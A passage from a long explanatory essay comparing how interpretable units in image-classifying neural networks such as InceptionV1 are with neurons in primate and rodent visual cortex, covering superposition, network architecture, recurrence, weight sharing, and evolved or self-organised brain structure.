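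Autoencoder features reportedly improved the fit between image classifiers and human brain scans, but this is indirect evidence about the brain at best. The method predicts brain responses from the network's features, so the improvement could come entirely from separating features in the network. Each point in a brain scan also averages over many neurons, so it would seem to respond to a mix of features even if every neuron responded to only one.

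Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues make a more theoretical argument in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) and its 2026 journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. They argue that a network trained to classify must represent the underlying features as linear mixtures, which methods for recovering sparse signals can then separate. To illustrate this, they added a vision transformer's activity for an elephant to its activity for a pink ball, and the sum resembled its activity for a picture of both. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution to the task, and nobody knows whether learning in the cortex comes close.

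A more specific test would look for the failure in the three-feature example. If two features share neurons, showing both should weaken the readout of each by an amount that depends on the angle between their directions. The test would need to account for normalization, which also weakens a neuron's response when a second stimulus appears.

### Theory after edges

Researchers can derive filters like those of V1 simple cells from the statistics of natural images and a goal such as sparse coding. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* notes that researchers have derived properties of complex cells in a similar way. Such a theory narrows the search for stimuli, since an experimenter who expects a Gabor filter needs to measure only its eight parameters. No theory yet gives a comparable formula for a V2 neuron or a unit in mixed3b.

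Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005) tried to extend the approach in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* by applying independent component analysis to the outputs of model complex cells instead of to pixels. The resulting features combined cells with the same position and orientation but different preferred stripe widths, because a sharp edge excites fine and coarse filters at the same place, while a grating excites only filters that match its stripes. The model predicts that cells after V1 respond to edges across a range of stripe widths. This prediction follows from image statistics, but it goes only a small step beyond edges and explains little about corners, textures or border ownership.

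Models with several layers also need part of the computation built in. According to *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, two-layer versions of independent component analysis produce units that resemble complex cells, but they usually include the energy model's squaring step from the start. Predictive coding, in which a network learns to predict its own input, can explain end-stopping in V1, but it is not clear whether it can explain complex cells' tolerance to phase.

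Efficient coding, the hypothesis that the brain makes the best use of limited resources, has had more success with textures. Its predictions can reverse depending on the limit. A system that can sample only part of the scene should devote more resources to the image statistics that vary most, since these carry the most information. If the limit is instead on how much it can transmit, as in the optic nerve, it should devote fewer resources to them.

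One such statistic is how often a block of four black or white pixels contains an even number of white ones. If this frequency were the same in every natural image, measuring it would be useless. *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2* reports that people are most sensitive to the statistics that vary most across natural images, as the sampling limit implies, and that this processing occurs mainly in V2. Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, extended the test to a 66-dimensional space of greyscale patterns. The theory predicted people's sensitivity in considerable detail, though they identified where its predictions failed.

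This is the best result so far for efficient coding after V1, but it concerns perception rather than single neurons. It predicts which statistics V2 should represent accurately, but many different sets of neurons could represent them accurately. In a later review, *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022) say that researchers know less about whether such adaptations occur beyond V1. *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System* attempts a theory of the whole hierarchy. Its simulations reproduce an uneven distribution of preferred orientations and altered responses to unfamiliar images, but these general properties don't identify specific mid-level features.

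There may be no theory of middle-layer features because they follow no regular pattern. If many different sets of features work equally well, the set a system learns could be a matter of chance. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both recur in several networks, which makes this unlikely as a general rule. But researchers found these detectors by inspecting units and had not predicted them from image statistics.

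### Missing words

Many features at middle depths also have no everyday name and, unlike edges, no standard mathematical description. If this is an important reason why understanding gets harder, features should be hardest to describe at middle depths and easier again once units respond to familiar objects. This fits InceptionV1, where many units in mixed3b are hard to describe and those in mixed4c are easier to name. It may also help explain why there is no catalogue of V2 features. The axis code for face cells may seem so simple partly because researchers already had a way to describe any face with a list of numbers.

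Muratore and colleagues found some support for this view in VGG-16, where recording is not a problem. The average unit's response contains steadily less information about brightness with depth. Information about contrast peaks in the third layer and information about orientation in the fifth, and both eventually fall below their levels in an untrained network. The usual terms for early vision therefore no longer describe single units well in deeper layers, because training has removed much of this information from them.

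Muratore and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the activity of a network layer or visual area in response to many views of several objects. Earlier research had found that this number rises and then falls with depth in deep networks, and they found the same pattern across four visual areas in anaesthetised rats. A middle stage with more dimensions needs a longer description, whatever terms are used. It is hard to know how far this applies to primates, because the rats saw only ten objects and their visual areas do not correspond neatly to primate V2 and V4.

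Researchers can fill some of the gap in vocabulary by coining new terms. The category "high-low frequency detector" did not exist until researchers studied those units, and it now describes them well. A lack of words mainly delays description, but it also makes a mechanism harder to explain when its intermediate steps have no names.

### What remains when recording is unlimited

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and know all its connections, so noise, short recording sessions and unknown wiring can't explain why its deep layers are still so hard to understand. They understand a much smaller share of InceptionV1's late units than of its early ones, and people still predict a unit's less extreme responses poorly. Some of this reflects where researchers have spent their time, but nobody has yet explained a deep unit from the pixels up.

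The cortex probably has the same remaining problems, since composition and a lack of theory would make neurons hard to understand even with perfect recordings. The comparison does not show how large these problems are in the cortex. Neuroscientists still debate the wiring of simple cells, which are only a few steps from the retina, so limits on recording seriously hinder understanding even before depth becomes an issue.

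Sparse autoencoders help separate the other causes in networks. Researchers have used them to find nameable features in mixed5b, but no deep mechanism as complete as the curve circuit. Superposition therefore probably accounts for much of the difficulty of describing late units, while composition seems to be the larger obstacle to explaining how late features arise. The missing curve detectors show that superposition can affect even a well-studied circuit, but in that case researchers already knew what kind of feature to look for.

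Superposition and missing vocabulary are harder to tell apart in mixed3b. Researchers could apply an autoencoder to the layer and count how many of the units that the OpenAI group failed to categorise split into features people can name. If most of them do, superposition was the main problem. If the resulting features are just as hard to name, researchers need better concepts for describing the layer. Gorton's examples show that some units do split, but not what proportion.

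## Whether architecture explains the difference

The architecture of a network or a brain area is the part of its design that learning does not change, such as the number of stages, the number of units in each and which units can connect. It might explain why some units are harder to understand than others in two ways, either of which could be true without the other. It might determine which stages people can understand, so that a different arrangement of layers would put the edge detectors at a different stage or make deep units clearer. Or the cortex might be harder to understand than a network because its architecture is more complicated.

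Researchers can test the idea about stages by training networks that differ only in architecture. The idea about the cortex is harder to test, because nobody can remove the feedback connections from a brain without changing the rest of it.

### A bottleneck like the optic nerve

All signals from the retina to V1 pass through the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than V1 has neurons. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) built this constraint into a network. Two convolutional layers represented the retina and up to four more represented the ventral stream, followed by two layers without convolution. The network learned to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. Most layers had 32 channels, but the researchers varied the number at the retina's output.

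When one layer of the network had 32 channels, most of its units preferred edges at one orientation. With four channels or fewer, they had centre-surround receptive fields, like ganglion cells, and the oriented units appeared one layer later. Adding a second narrow layer to stand for the LGN gave both narrow layers centre-surround fields and moved the oriented units to a later layer again. A layer with few channels may favour round filters because each one responds a little to edges at every angle, whereas an oriented filter misses edges at right angles to it. The oriented units took most of their input from centre-surround units lined up along the edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple cells.

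*Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) gives a different reason for the result. In backpropagation, the error signals travel back through the same narrow layer, so a bottleneck also limits what the early layers can learn from. Centre-surround fields still appeared when only the error signals were restricted, but the units became oriented when only the forward path was narrow. The bottleneck may therefore work by restricting the error signals, which makes it less certain that the optic nerve has the same effect on real retinas. According to the paper, researchers think retinal receptive fields develop without such signals.

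In these experiments, architecture determined where the edge detectors appeared, but it did not make the later layers easier to interpret. With or without a bottleneck, units beyond the first cortical layer had receptive fields with complex shapes that were neither clearly oriented nor round. Lindsey and colleagues mapped each unit with a linear approximation, which works poorly for strongly nonlinear units, so another method might have found more order.

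### How later layers affect the early ones

The number of cortical layers also changed the retina. With four cortical layers and the narrowest bottleneck, a linear filter explained about 90% of the variance in the retina's output. With fewer cortical layers, the retina became less linear and kept less information about the image, but its output made the object categories easier to separate. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that an early stage faces a tradeoff between passing on the image and extracting features, and that it can leave more of the extraction to later stages if there are many of them.

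Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a similar pattern in networks with two to five layers and six first-layer filters. First-layer units were more selective in the two-layer networks than in the deeper ones, responding strongly to a small share of images and favouring one category more. In Slapik's examples, a selective filter showing a red square on a blue background responds more to aeroplanes than to birds, while a less selective one showing a green line above a pink line responds about equally to both.

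These networks were small, and selectivity is not the same as interpretability. Still, the two studies suggest that the early units of deep networks are simple partly because so many layers follow them. This is the best support for the idea that architecture determines which stages people can interpret.

The mouse complicates the idea that a more elaborate visual system must be harder to interpret at every stage. *MouseNet* (Shi, Tripp and colleagues, 2022) notes that the mouse's visual system is shallower than the primate's, and *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that shallow networks best match recordings from mouse visual cortex. Yet fewer than 10% of neurons there fit the textbook model. Perhaps mouse V1 has to extract more specific features because fewer stages follow it. Lindsey and colleagues made this prediction about retinas, so extending it to V1 is speculative.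 The most common ganglion cell in the mouse retina seems to detect predators overhead, while about half of primate ganglion cells are midget cells, which are close to linear filters. But primates also have nonlinear ganglion cells, so the two retinas differ only in proportions.

### Branches in InceptionV1

From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 consists of four parallel branches that cannot exchange information until the layer ends. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that related units gather in the same branch. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b, including the double-curve and spiral units, are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has 96 of the layer's 480 units. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of being there, the probability that all 30 would be is 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish colour from black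 and white are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 units.

Voss and colleagues argued against the explanation that large filters suit curves better. They noted that mixed3a also has a 5×5 branch, but without curve units, and that the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has no colour units, although the two layers contain fairly similar features. They suspect a feedback loop during training. If the first part of a branch happened to contain features useful for detecting curves, the second part would learn curves, and training would then improve those features in the first part.

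A similar split appears in the first layer of AlexNet, a network its designers divided in two to fit on two graphics processors. One half learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned coarse colour filters. The same split appeared when people retrained the network, and when they trained it on scenes instead of objects.

Voss and colleagues then studied networks whose first two layers had no branches, decomposing the weights between those layers into their main components while ignoring the weights' signs. The largest component separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate units for fine patterns from those for coarse ones. The groups therefore exist without branches, and a branched architecture mainly sorts them into separate places. This helps researchers find related units, but it does not make an obscure unit easier to describe. Researchers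 using sparse autoencoders found similar specialisation in mixed4a to mixed4e, though many features in those layers were spread over several branches.

The cortex has similar groupings. In V2, some stripes of tissue contain colour-selective neurons, while others respond to orientation or brightness. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists who commented on the article, wrote that many of their colleagues would expect specialised areas to require developmental mechanisms specific to each area. The networks formed their groupings without such mechanisms.

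### Untrained networks that match the cortex

Architecture might make a network resemble the cortex even before training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and humans. Some convolutional designs matched the recordings nearly as well as classic trained models. According to the study's code repository, *untrained_models_of_visual_cortex*, these designs all shrink the grid of positions from layer to layer while increasing the number of channels. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (2025), Wang and Ponce took the result to mean that structure alone can help explain the match.

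Part of the match in such studies can come from the fitted weighted sum that predicts each neuron's responses, because a very wide random network provides many different features to combine. Another method, which needs no fitting, measures how much the activity differs between each pair of images, separately in the network and the brain, and then correlates the two sets of differences. *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutengger, 2026) applied this method to brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. In V1, an untrained network matched the brain activity as well as one trained with backpropagation.

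*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that networks with random weights matched the brain better than trained classifiers did by both methods. But an automated search had selected their architectures for matching the brain, so the designs were in a sense fitted to brain data.

Comparisons of trained networks seem to contradict all this. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) used human brain scans to make controlled comparisons among 224 models and found that architecture mattered less than training images. Their preprint, *Large-scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reported that convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well when other factors were the same. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues had found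 something similar for nine architectures, after training and fitting, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*.

Both findings can be true because training can make up for differences in architecture. Suppose an untrained convolutional network scores 40 and an untrained transformer scores 20, and training on the same photographs brings both to 50. Architecture would seem to matter a great deal before training and hardly at all afterwards. The trained models in such surveys are also designs that people kept because they worked, so the surveys leave out most architectures that would do badly.

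### Why alignment is not interpretability

These studies measure alignment, meaning how well a network's activity matches the brain's. A well-aligned network can still have units that nobody can describe, partly because the usual scores measure a layer as a whole. Patrick Mineault points out in the xcorr post that the score on BrainScore does not change if someone rotates the layer's activity, replacing each unit with a mixture of the layer's units.

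Suppose that unit a outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for cars, and unit b does the reverse. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units:

u = (a + b)/√2, v = (b − a)/√2.

Unit u now outputs 0.71 for both dogs and cars, so it has become polysemantic. The distance between the activity for a dog and for a car is still √2, so an alignment score based on such distances stays the same. Bau and colleagues found that rotation makes units much harder to name, so how easily units can be named depends on something these scores don't measure.

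The part of a network that matches the brain may also be small. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that they shared certain dimensions (directions in a layer's activity). The dimensions that most networks shared best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A good score can therefore depend on a few dimensions and give no information about what most units do. *Representation Biases* adds that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to the features' importance, which can bias comparisons with the brain.

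For the same reason, the untrained networks do not show that architecture makes units readable. Pospisil and colleagues' copy of AlexNet with random weights, for example, had few units that resembled V4 neurons.

### Feedback and lateral connections

The cortex has feedback and lateral connections, which a standard classifier lacks. These connections form loops, and neuroscientists call processing that uses them recurrent. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one such connection running parallel to it. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* notes that the connections within an area include both excitatory and inhibitory ones.

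A loop makes a neuron's response depend on time and on its neighbours. Suppose an image gives neuron A an input of 1 and neuron B an input of 0.8, and each neuron subtracts half of the other's previous output from its own input.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Settled | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The feedforward inputs alone predict B's response correctly only at the first step. By the end, B's response has halved, and A responds twice as strongly as B. A feedforward network could do the same calculation with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. Recurrence therefore makes neurons harder to explain much as depth does, by adding steps between the image and the response.

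Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, looked for signs of recurrent processing in macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). They used "challenge images", which monkeys recognise but feedforward networks tend to get wrong. The top layers of feedforward networks predicted about 50% of the variance due to the image at the start of the IT response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. For many of the challenge images, a simple classifier could read the object's identity from IT activity only in this later period.

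The late responses are therefore useful for recognition, and feedforward networks largely fail to predict them. The drop in prediction does not by itself prove that feedback is the cause, since neurons also adapt during a response. In a follow-up study, described in Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, Kar and James DiCarlo concluded that robust recognition needs fast recurrent processing through part of the prefrontal cortex. If so, part of the explanation for an IT response is outside the ventral stream.

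*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports that, in people, recurrent activity changes early visual cortex first and later an object-selective region called LOC, where it shifts the features from medium to high complexity. A description of what LOC represents would then have to specify a time. A classifier's unit outputs one number per image, but a neuron fires spikes over time, and experimenters who count spikes over a long window average out such changes, including the switch in face cells' preferred axis.

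Feedback may matter less for easy images. *Beyond core object recognition* cites several lines of evidence that recognition at a glance is largely feedforward, though partly hidden objects seem to need more than feedforward processing. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that researchers had thought required it. A feedforward network that solves such a task shows that the task doesn't require feedback, but the brain may use feedback anyway.

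### Cell types and layers within an area

A unit in mixed3b can excite some units in the next layer and inhibit others, while a cortical neuron generally does only one or the other, a rule known as Dale's law. A cortical version of the curve circuit would therefore need extra inhibitory cells to supply many of its negative weights. Nolan and Hawes add that neurons differ in how they turn input into firing, even within one circuit, whereas every unit in InceptionV1 uses the same ReLU.

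Cell types can also make a system easier to understand. The retina sends its signals through 20 to 30 types of ganglion cell. The cells of each type together cover the whole visual field and perform much the same calculation, so someone who knows a cell's type knows most of what it does.

In V1, most simple cells are in layer 4, which sends its output to layers 2 and 3, where most complex cells are. In Lindsey and colleagues' network, most units in the first cortical layer behaved like simple cells and most in the second like complex cells, so they suggest that V1 corresponds to several network layers. Counting each cortical area as a single layer therefore underestimates the depth of the cortex.

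### Weight sharing

Because the units in a convolutional layer share weights, researchers who understand one unit also understand its copies at every other position. Olah's essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, estimates that in networks trained on ImageNet, weight sharing often reduces the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more.

The factor equals the number of positions in a channel's grid. For a standard image 224 pixels wide, the grid of conv2d0 is 112 by 112, so each unit has 12,544 copies. By mixed3b, the grid is 28 by 28 and each unit has 784 copies. The five early layers of InceptionV1 contain about 2.2 million units counting every copy, but only 1,056 distinct ones, so their average factor is closer to 2,000. Either factor is large enough to let a small group compile a catalogue that it otherwise could not.

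V1 has no such mechanism for copying weights, but its neurons might still come in a limited number of kinds. Lindsey and colleagues trained a version of their network in which each retinal unit had its own weights. The trained units still had centre-surround fields and formed two clear groups of near-copies, on-centre and off-centre. However, the researchers had started from a network trained with shared weights, and V1 neurons probably wouldn't group as neatly because their receptive fields vary much more. If V1 neurons do fall into groups, the relevant number is the number of groups, which is presumably far smaller than 150 million.

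### Is early vision like a convolutional network?

A dispute in 2021 also centred on weight sharing. Mineault claimed on Twitter that early visual processing is nothing like a convolutional network. In the xcorr post, he conceded that this was "a little over-the-top" and collected the replies.

He argued that what we see varies across the visual field. The ground looks unlike the sky, and hands are usually in the lower half. At the centre of gaze, the retina has no blue-sensitive cones, and curvature selectivity is stronger. Mineault used brain scans to weight the units of VGG-19 by how well they predicted V1, then synthesized an image to excite the weighted sum. The image had coarser patterns further from the centre, many lines pointing towards the centre, and more curves near it, unlike an image made without the weighting. A network that applies the same filters everywhere does not have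 these biases.

Some of the replies questioned how much this matters. Blake Richards argued that if the statistics of the input are the same everywhere, learning could give V1 similar filters at every position without copying. Yann LeCun, who had trained the digit-reading network of 1989, pointed out that unsupervised learning could also produce separate filters for each position. On this view, weight sharing is mostly a way to learn from less data. Mineault, however, cited a result in which vision transformers classified ImageNet photographs well but predicted the responses of single neurons less well than convolutional networks did. This suggests that convolution captures something about the cortex beyond what good classification requires, although Conwell and colleagues later found no such gap in brain scans of higher areas.

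The success of small convolutional models of V1 also supports the other side. In the two-layer model from *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, reducing the first layer to 16 filters, which were Gabor-like or centre-surround, hardly affected the predictions, but reducing the second layer below 320 filters made them considerably worse.

The good predictions do not settle the dispute, because most of the recordings on BrainScore come from neurons that respond to the area just around the centre of gaze, and so cannot show whether filters differ across the visual field. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about which ones a model has to reproduce. A convolutional network seems to be a good model of how V1 processes one patch of an image, but a poor model of how V1 covers the whole scene. Most of the similarities between edge, curve and boundary detectors in the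 two systems concern single patches, so Mineault's objection does not apply to them.

### Which difference architecture accounts for

Architecture doesn't explain why late stages are harder to understand than early ones, except insofar as depth is part of the architecture. InceptionV1 has no feedback, spikes or cell types, and it shares its weights across image positions, yet researchers understand its late layers much less well than its early ones. The same is true of VGG-16, which has a simpler architecture with no parallel branches.

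Architecture better explains part of the gap between networks and the cortex. The cortex has no weight sharing, so it has more distinct units to study, and its feedback connections mean that each response has more causes and changes over time. The clearest measured example is that convolutional networks predict late IT responses poorly.

But much of that gap comes from missing data. If neuroscientists could measure all of a simple cell's inputs, they could probably settle much of the debate about its wiring despite the feedback. If researchers could record only a few hundred of InceptionV1's units and couldn't see its weights, its simple architecture would help them much less.

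## Whether evolved structure explains the difference

The cortex's architecture makes single neurons harder to explain than network units. The brain as a whole could still be easier to interpret than a network if evolution gave it regions with fixed functions. This idea came up in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in a debate about whether neural networks are needlessly hard to understand.

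### The case for readable brains

Nathan Helm-Burger, a commenter who had spent years studying the brain, agreed that biological networks are hard to interpret connection by connection. He argued that they are easier to interpret as systems, because they are modular and can rewire themselves only locally. For example, the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain, has a specific job and lies in the same place in different people and even different species. To illustrate the limit on rewiring, he compared a neuron to a house in San Diego whose line to a Manhattan neighbourhood can move a few buildings over but not to Washington. If he is right, someone with electrodes in their brain could not hide their fear from a neuroscientist by shifting the activity to another region.

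Another participant replied that fixed wiring proves little, because an artificial network's wiring is fixed too. Training changes only the strengths of its connections, yet this can produce very different functions. Participants also disagreed about how flexible the cortex is. It seems less specialised than the substantia nigra and takes up more of the brain in cleverer animals, but Helm-Burger thought people exaggerate its flexibility. In his thought experiment, an infant who lost half of the prefrontal cortex and gained the same amount of visual cortex would grow up seeing very well and planning very badly.

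For the visual cortex, the argument depends on whether evolution fixed what each region does and whether knowing the regions helps explain the neurons in them.

### The domain or the matrices

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the post that started the debate, 1a3orn (2023) argued instead that models are hard to interpret mainly because of what they learn about, not because they consist of large matrices. A network trained on images develops detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces because images contain those things, and any other system that performed as well would have to represent them too. 1a3orn wrote mostly about language models, and expected brain-like networks of spiking neurons to be even harder to interpret because their units are not synchronized.

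One commenter objected that the structure is itself a problem because networks store features in superposition, but admitted they had no rigorous argument. 1a3orn agreed that the post had understated the practical difficulties.

Experiments on image classifiers give each side some support. Bau and colleagues' rotation made a layer's units much harder to name without losing any information, so the same knowledge can be stored in a more or less readable form. But people's ability to predict units varied only modestly across the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, even though the networks differed greatly in design. The domain may limit how simple an explanation can be, while a system's structure determines how close it comes to that limit. Another commenter pointed out that evolution did not select brains for being easy to understand, so they may not come close to it.

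### Edge detectors before experience

Hubel and Wiesel tested how much of V1's structure exists before an animal has seen anything. In *Receptive Fields of Cells in Striate Cortex of Very Young, Visually Inexperienced Kittens* (1963), they recorded from kittens as young as eight days old, about when their eyes open. The cells responded sluggishly, but many already preferred edges at a particular angle. Some later researchers found fewer selective cells in such kittens. In 1974 Wiesel and Hubel reported orderly orientation columns in infant macaques with no visual experience.

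Experience can undo this early structure. In another 1963 study, Wiesel and Hubel kept one eye of each kitten closed for the first two or three months of life. Afterwards only one of 84 cells responded to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no comparable effect. Closing both of a kitten's eyes did less damage than one would expect from disuse alone, which suggests that inputs from the two eyes compete for cells.

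Genes need not specify the filter of an edge detector that exists before the eyes open. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina during development. In *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (2008), Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field applied an efficient-coding method to simulated patterns of this kind and obtained filters resembling those of simple cells. The same learning rule could therefore apply first to internally generated patterns and later to real images.

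The strongest evidence that input shapes the cortex comes from ferrets. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the retina grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. Neurons there became tuned to orientation about as sharply as V1 neurons, and those with similar preferences clustered together. But the orientation map was less orderly than in V1, and the sideways connections were less regular. The auditory cortex apparently kept some of its own organisation while taking on much of the function of a visual area.

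In a companion study, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired one side of the brain in ferrets and used the normal side to train them to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light then reached only the rewired side, the ferrets responded to it as a light.

These results weaken the premise that a region's function is fixed. Evolution normally determines which signals reach a region, and much of the region's function seems to result from those signals.

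### The same map in different species

Orientation maps seem to be good evidence that the layout of V1 is inherited. In many mammals, the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface of V1, and regions preferring every angle meet at points called pinwheels. *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex* (Kaschube et al., 2010) compared maps from ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates), whose ancestors separated more than 65 million years ago. In all three, the number of pinwheels in an area of Λ² was close to π, where Λ is the distance over which the columns repeat. A spacing of 0.8 millimetres, for example, would give about π/0.64, or 4.9, pinwheels per square millimetre.

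Genes are unlikely to specify that number. Kaschube and colleagues showed that a class of models in which the map organises itself during development predicts the layout, provided long-range suppression between neurons dominates. If so, evolution would need to supply only the conditions for self-organisation, and different species would arrive at the same layout.

The map also isn't necessary for edge detection, since mouse V1 has orientation-tuned neurons but no orderly columns. Researchers can use a map to find neurons with a given preference, but not to explain how those neurons acquire it.

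### Why face patches are where they are

Macaques raised without seeing faces did not develop face patches, even though these patches lie in similar places in different macaques and so seem to fit Helm-Burger's description of fixed modules. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported this in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), after raising monkeys whose keepers wore welding masks. The monkeys did develop patches for other categories, such as hands. Monkeys raised normally preferred to look at faces even before their face patches appeared, but the deprived monkeys did not prefer faces.

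Arcaro and Livingstone had also scanned newborn macaques for *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (2017). Activity in regions that represent the same part of the visual field rose and fell together, and this organisation already extended into IT. They proposed that this organisation determines where face patches form. In their account, monkeys look directly at faces, so faces usually fall on the centre of the retina and activate the parts of IT connected to it. Repeated activity then makes those parts selective for faces.

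An earlier experiment from Livingstone's laboratory supports this account. In *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex* (2014), Krishna Srihasam, Justin Vincent and Livingstone trained seven young monkeys intensively on three sets of shapes, including letter-like symbols. The monkeys developed a patch for each set, and the patches lay in similar places in different animals, whatever the order of training. No region of monkey cortex can have evolved specifically for letters, so a consistent location is weak evidence that a region evolved for its function.

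People may not need to see faces to develop a brain region that responds preferentially to them. N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) asked people blind from birth to touch 3D-printed faces and other objects. A region near the usual site of face selectivity responded more to the faces, perhaps because its existing connections with other parts of the brain predispose it to do so. But blind people experience faces through touch and conversation, so this does not establish that the preference is innate.

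### Whether selection produces modules

In some simulations, selection does produce modular systems. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved circuits of simple logic gates. One goal was to compute

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With this goal held constant, evolution usually found tangled circuits that worked but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a second one with OR in place of AND. The circuits that evolved had a separate module for each XOR and another to combine them.

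The modules helped because the two goals require mostly the same computation. A straightforward circuit needs four gates for each XOR, plus two more for AND or three for OR. When the goal changes, evolution can keep the eight gates that compute the two XORs and change only the rest. Modules did not evolve when the changing goals had no such parts in common.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) obtained modules with a constant goal in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Their networks looked at eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns were present on both the left and the right. In one version, selection rewarded only performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost. They scored modularity with

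Q = (share of connections inside modules) − (share expected by chance).

If a network has two equal halves, about half of its connections would fall within the halves by chance. If 18 of 20 connections do, the modularity score Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. After 25,000 generations, the typical score was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Many of the networks evolved with the cost had separate modules for the left and the right.

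Long connections also use energy and space in the brain, so this explanation is plausible for the cortex. However, both experiments used tasks built from separable parts. Recognising a dog in a photograph may not divide so neatly, in which case keeping connections short could produce compact groups of neurons whose functions are still hard to name.

### The genomic bottleneck

Evolved wiring might also be simple because the genome is too small to specify anything complicated. Anthony Zador (2019) made this argument for the whole brain in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, and a rough calculation for human V1 illustrates it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Identifying one target among 150 million neurons takes about 27 bits. If each neuron made 1,000 connections, a full list would take

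150 million × 1,000 × 27 ≈ 4 trillion bits,

nearly 700 times the capacity of the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules that apply to many neurons at once, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". Zador argued that this bottleneck favours simple, reusable circuits.

Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each unit of a network a short label. A much smaller "genomic" network then computed the weight between any two units from their labels. This compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and some of them performed almost as well before any further training as fully trained networks. On more complex problems, the compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks.

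A short recipe for the weights does not explain what they compute. A few lines of code can generate a pattern that nobody can describe, and the genomic network is itself a neural network that would need interpreting. The genomic bottleneck also limits only the wiring that an animal inherits. Experience later changes the strengths of a vast number of connections, and the genome does not have to store those changes.

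### A modular system that resisted analysis

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how the brain works if evolution had made it perfectly modular. They applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers designed it with distinct parts, such as registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. Their simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 transistors without noise, along with all the connections.

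The processor's "behaviours" were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall!*. When Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors contributes to a basic operation that only one of the games required, so it would be a mistake to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. Some transistors also had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn, although their function was not directly related to brightness.

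Other methods recovered a few real features, such as signals related to the processor's clock. But the analyses did not reveal how the chip's parts work together to process information, which the engineers who built it understood.

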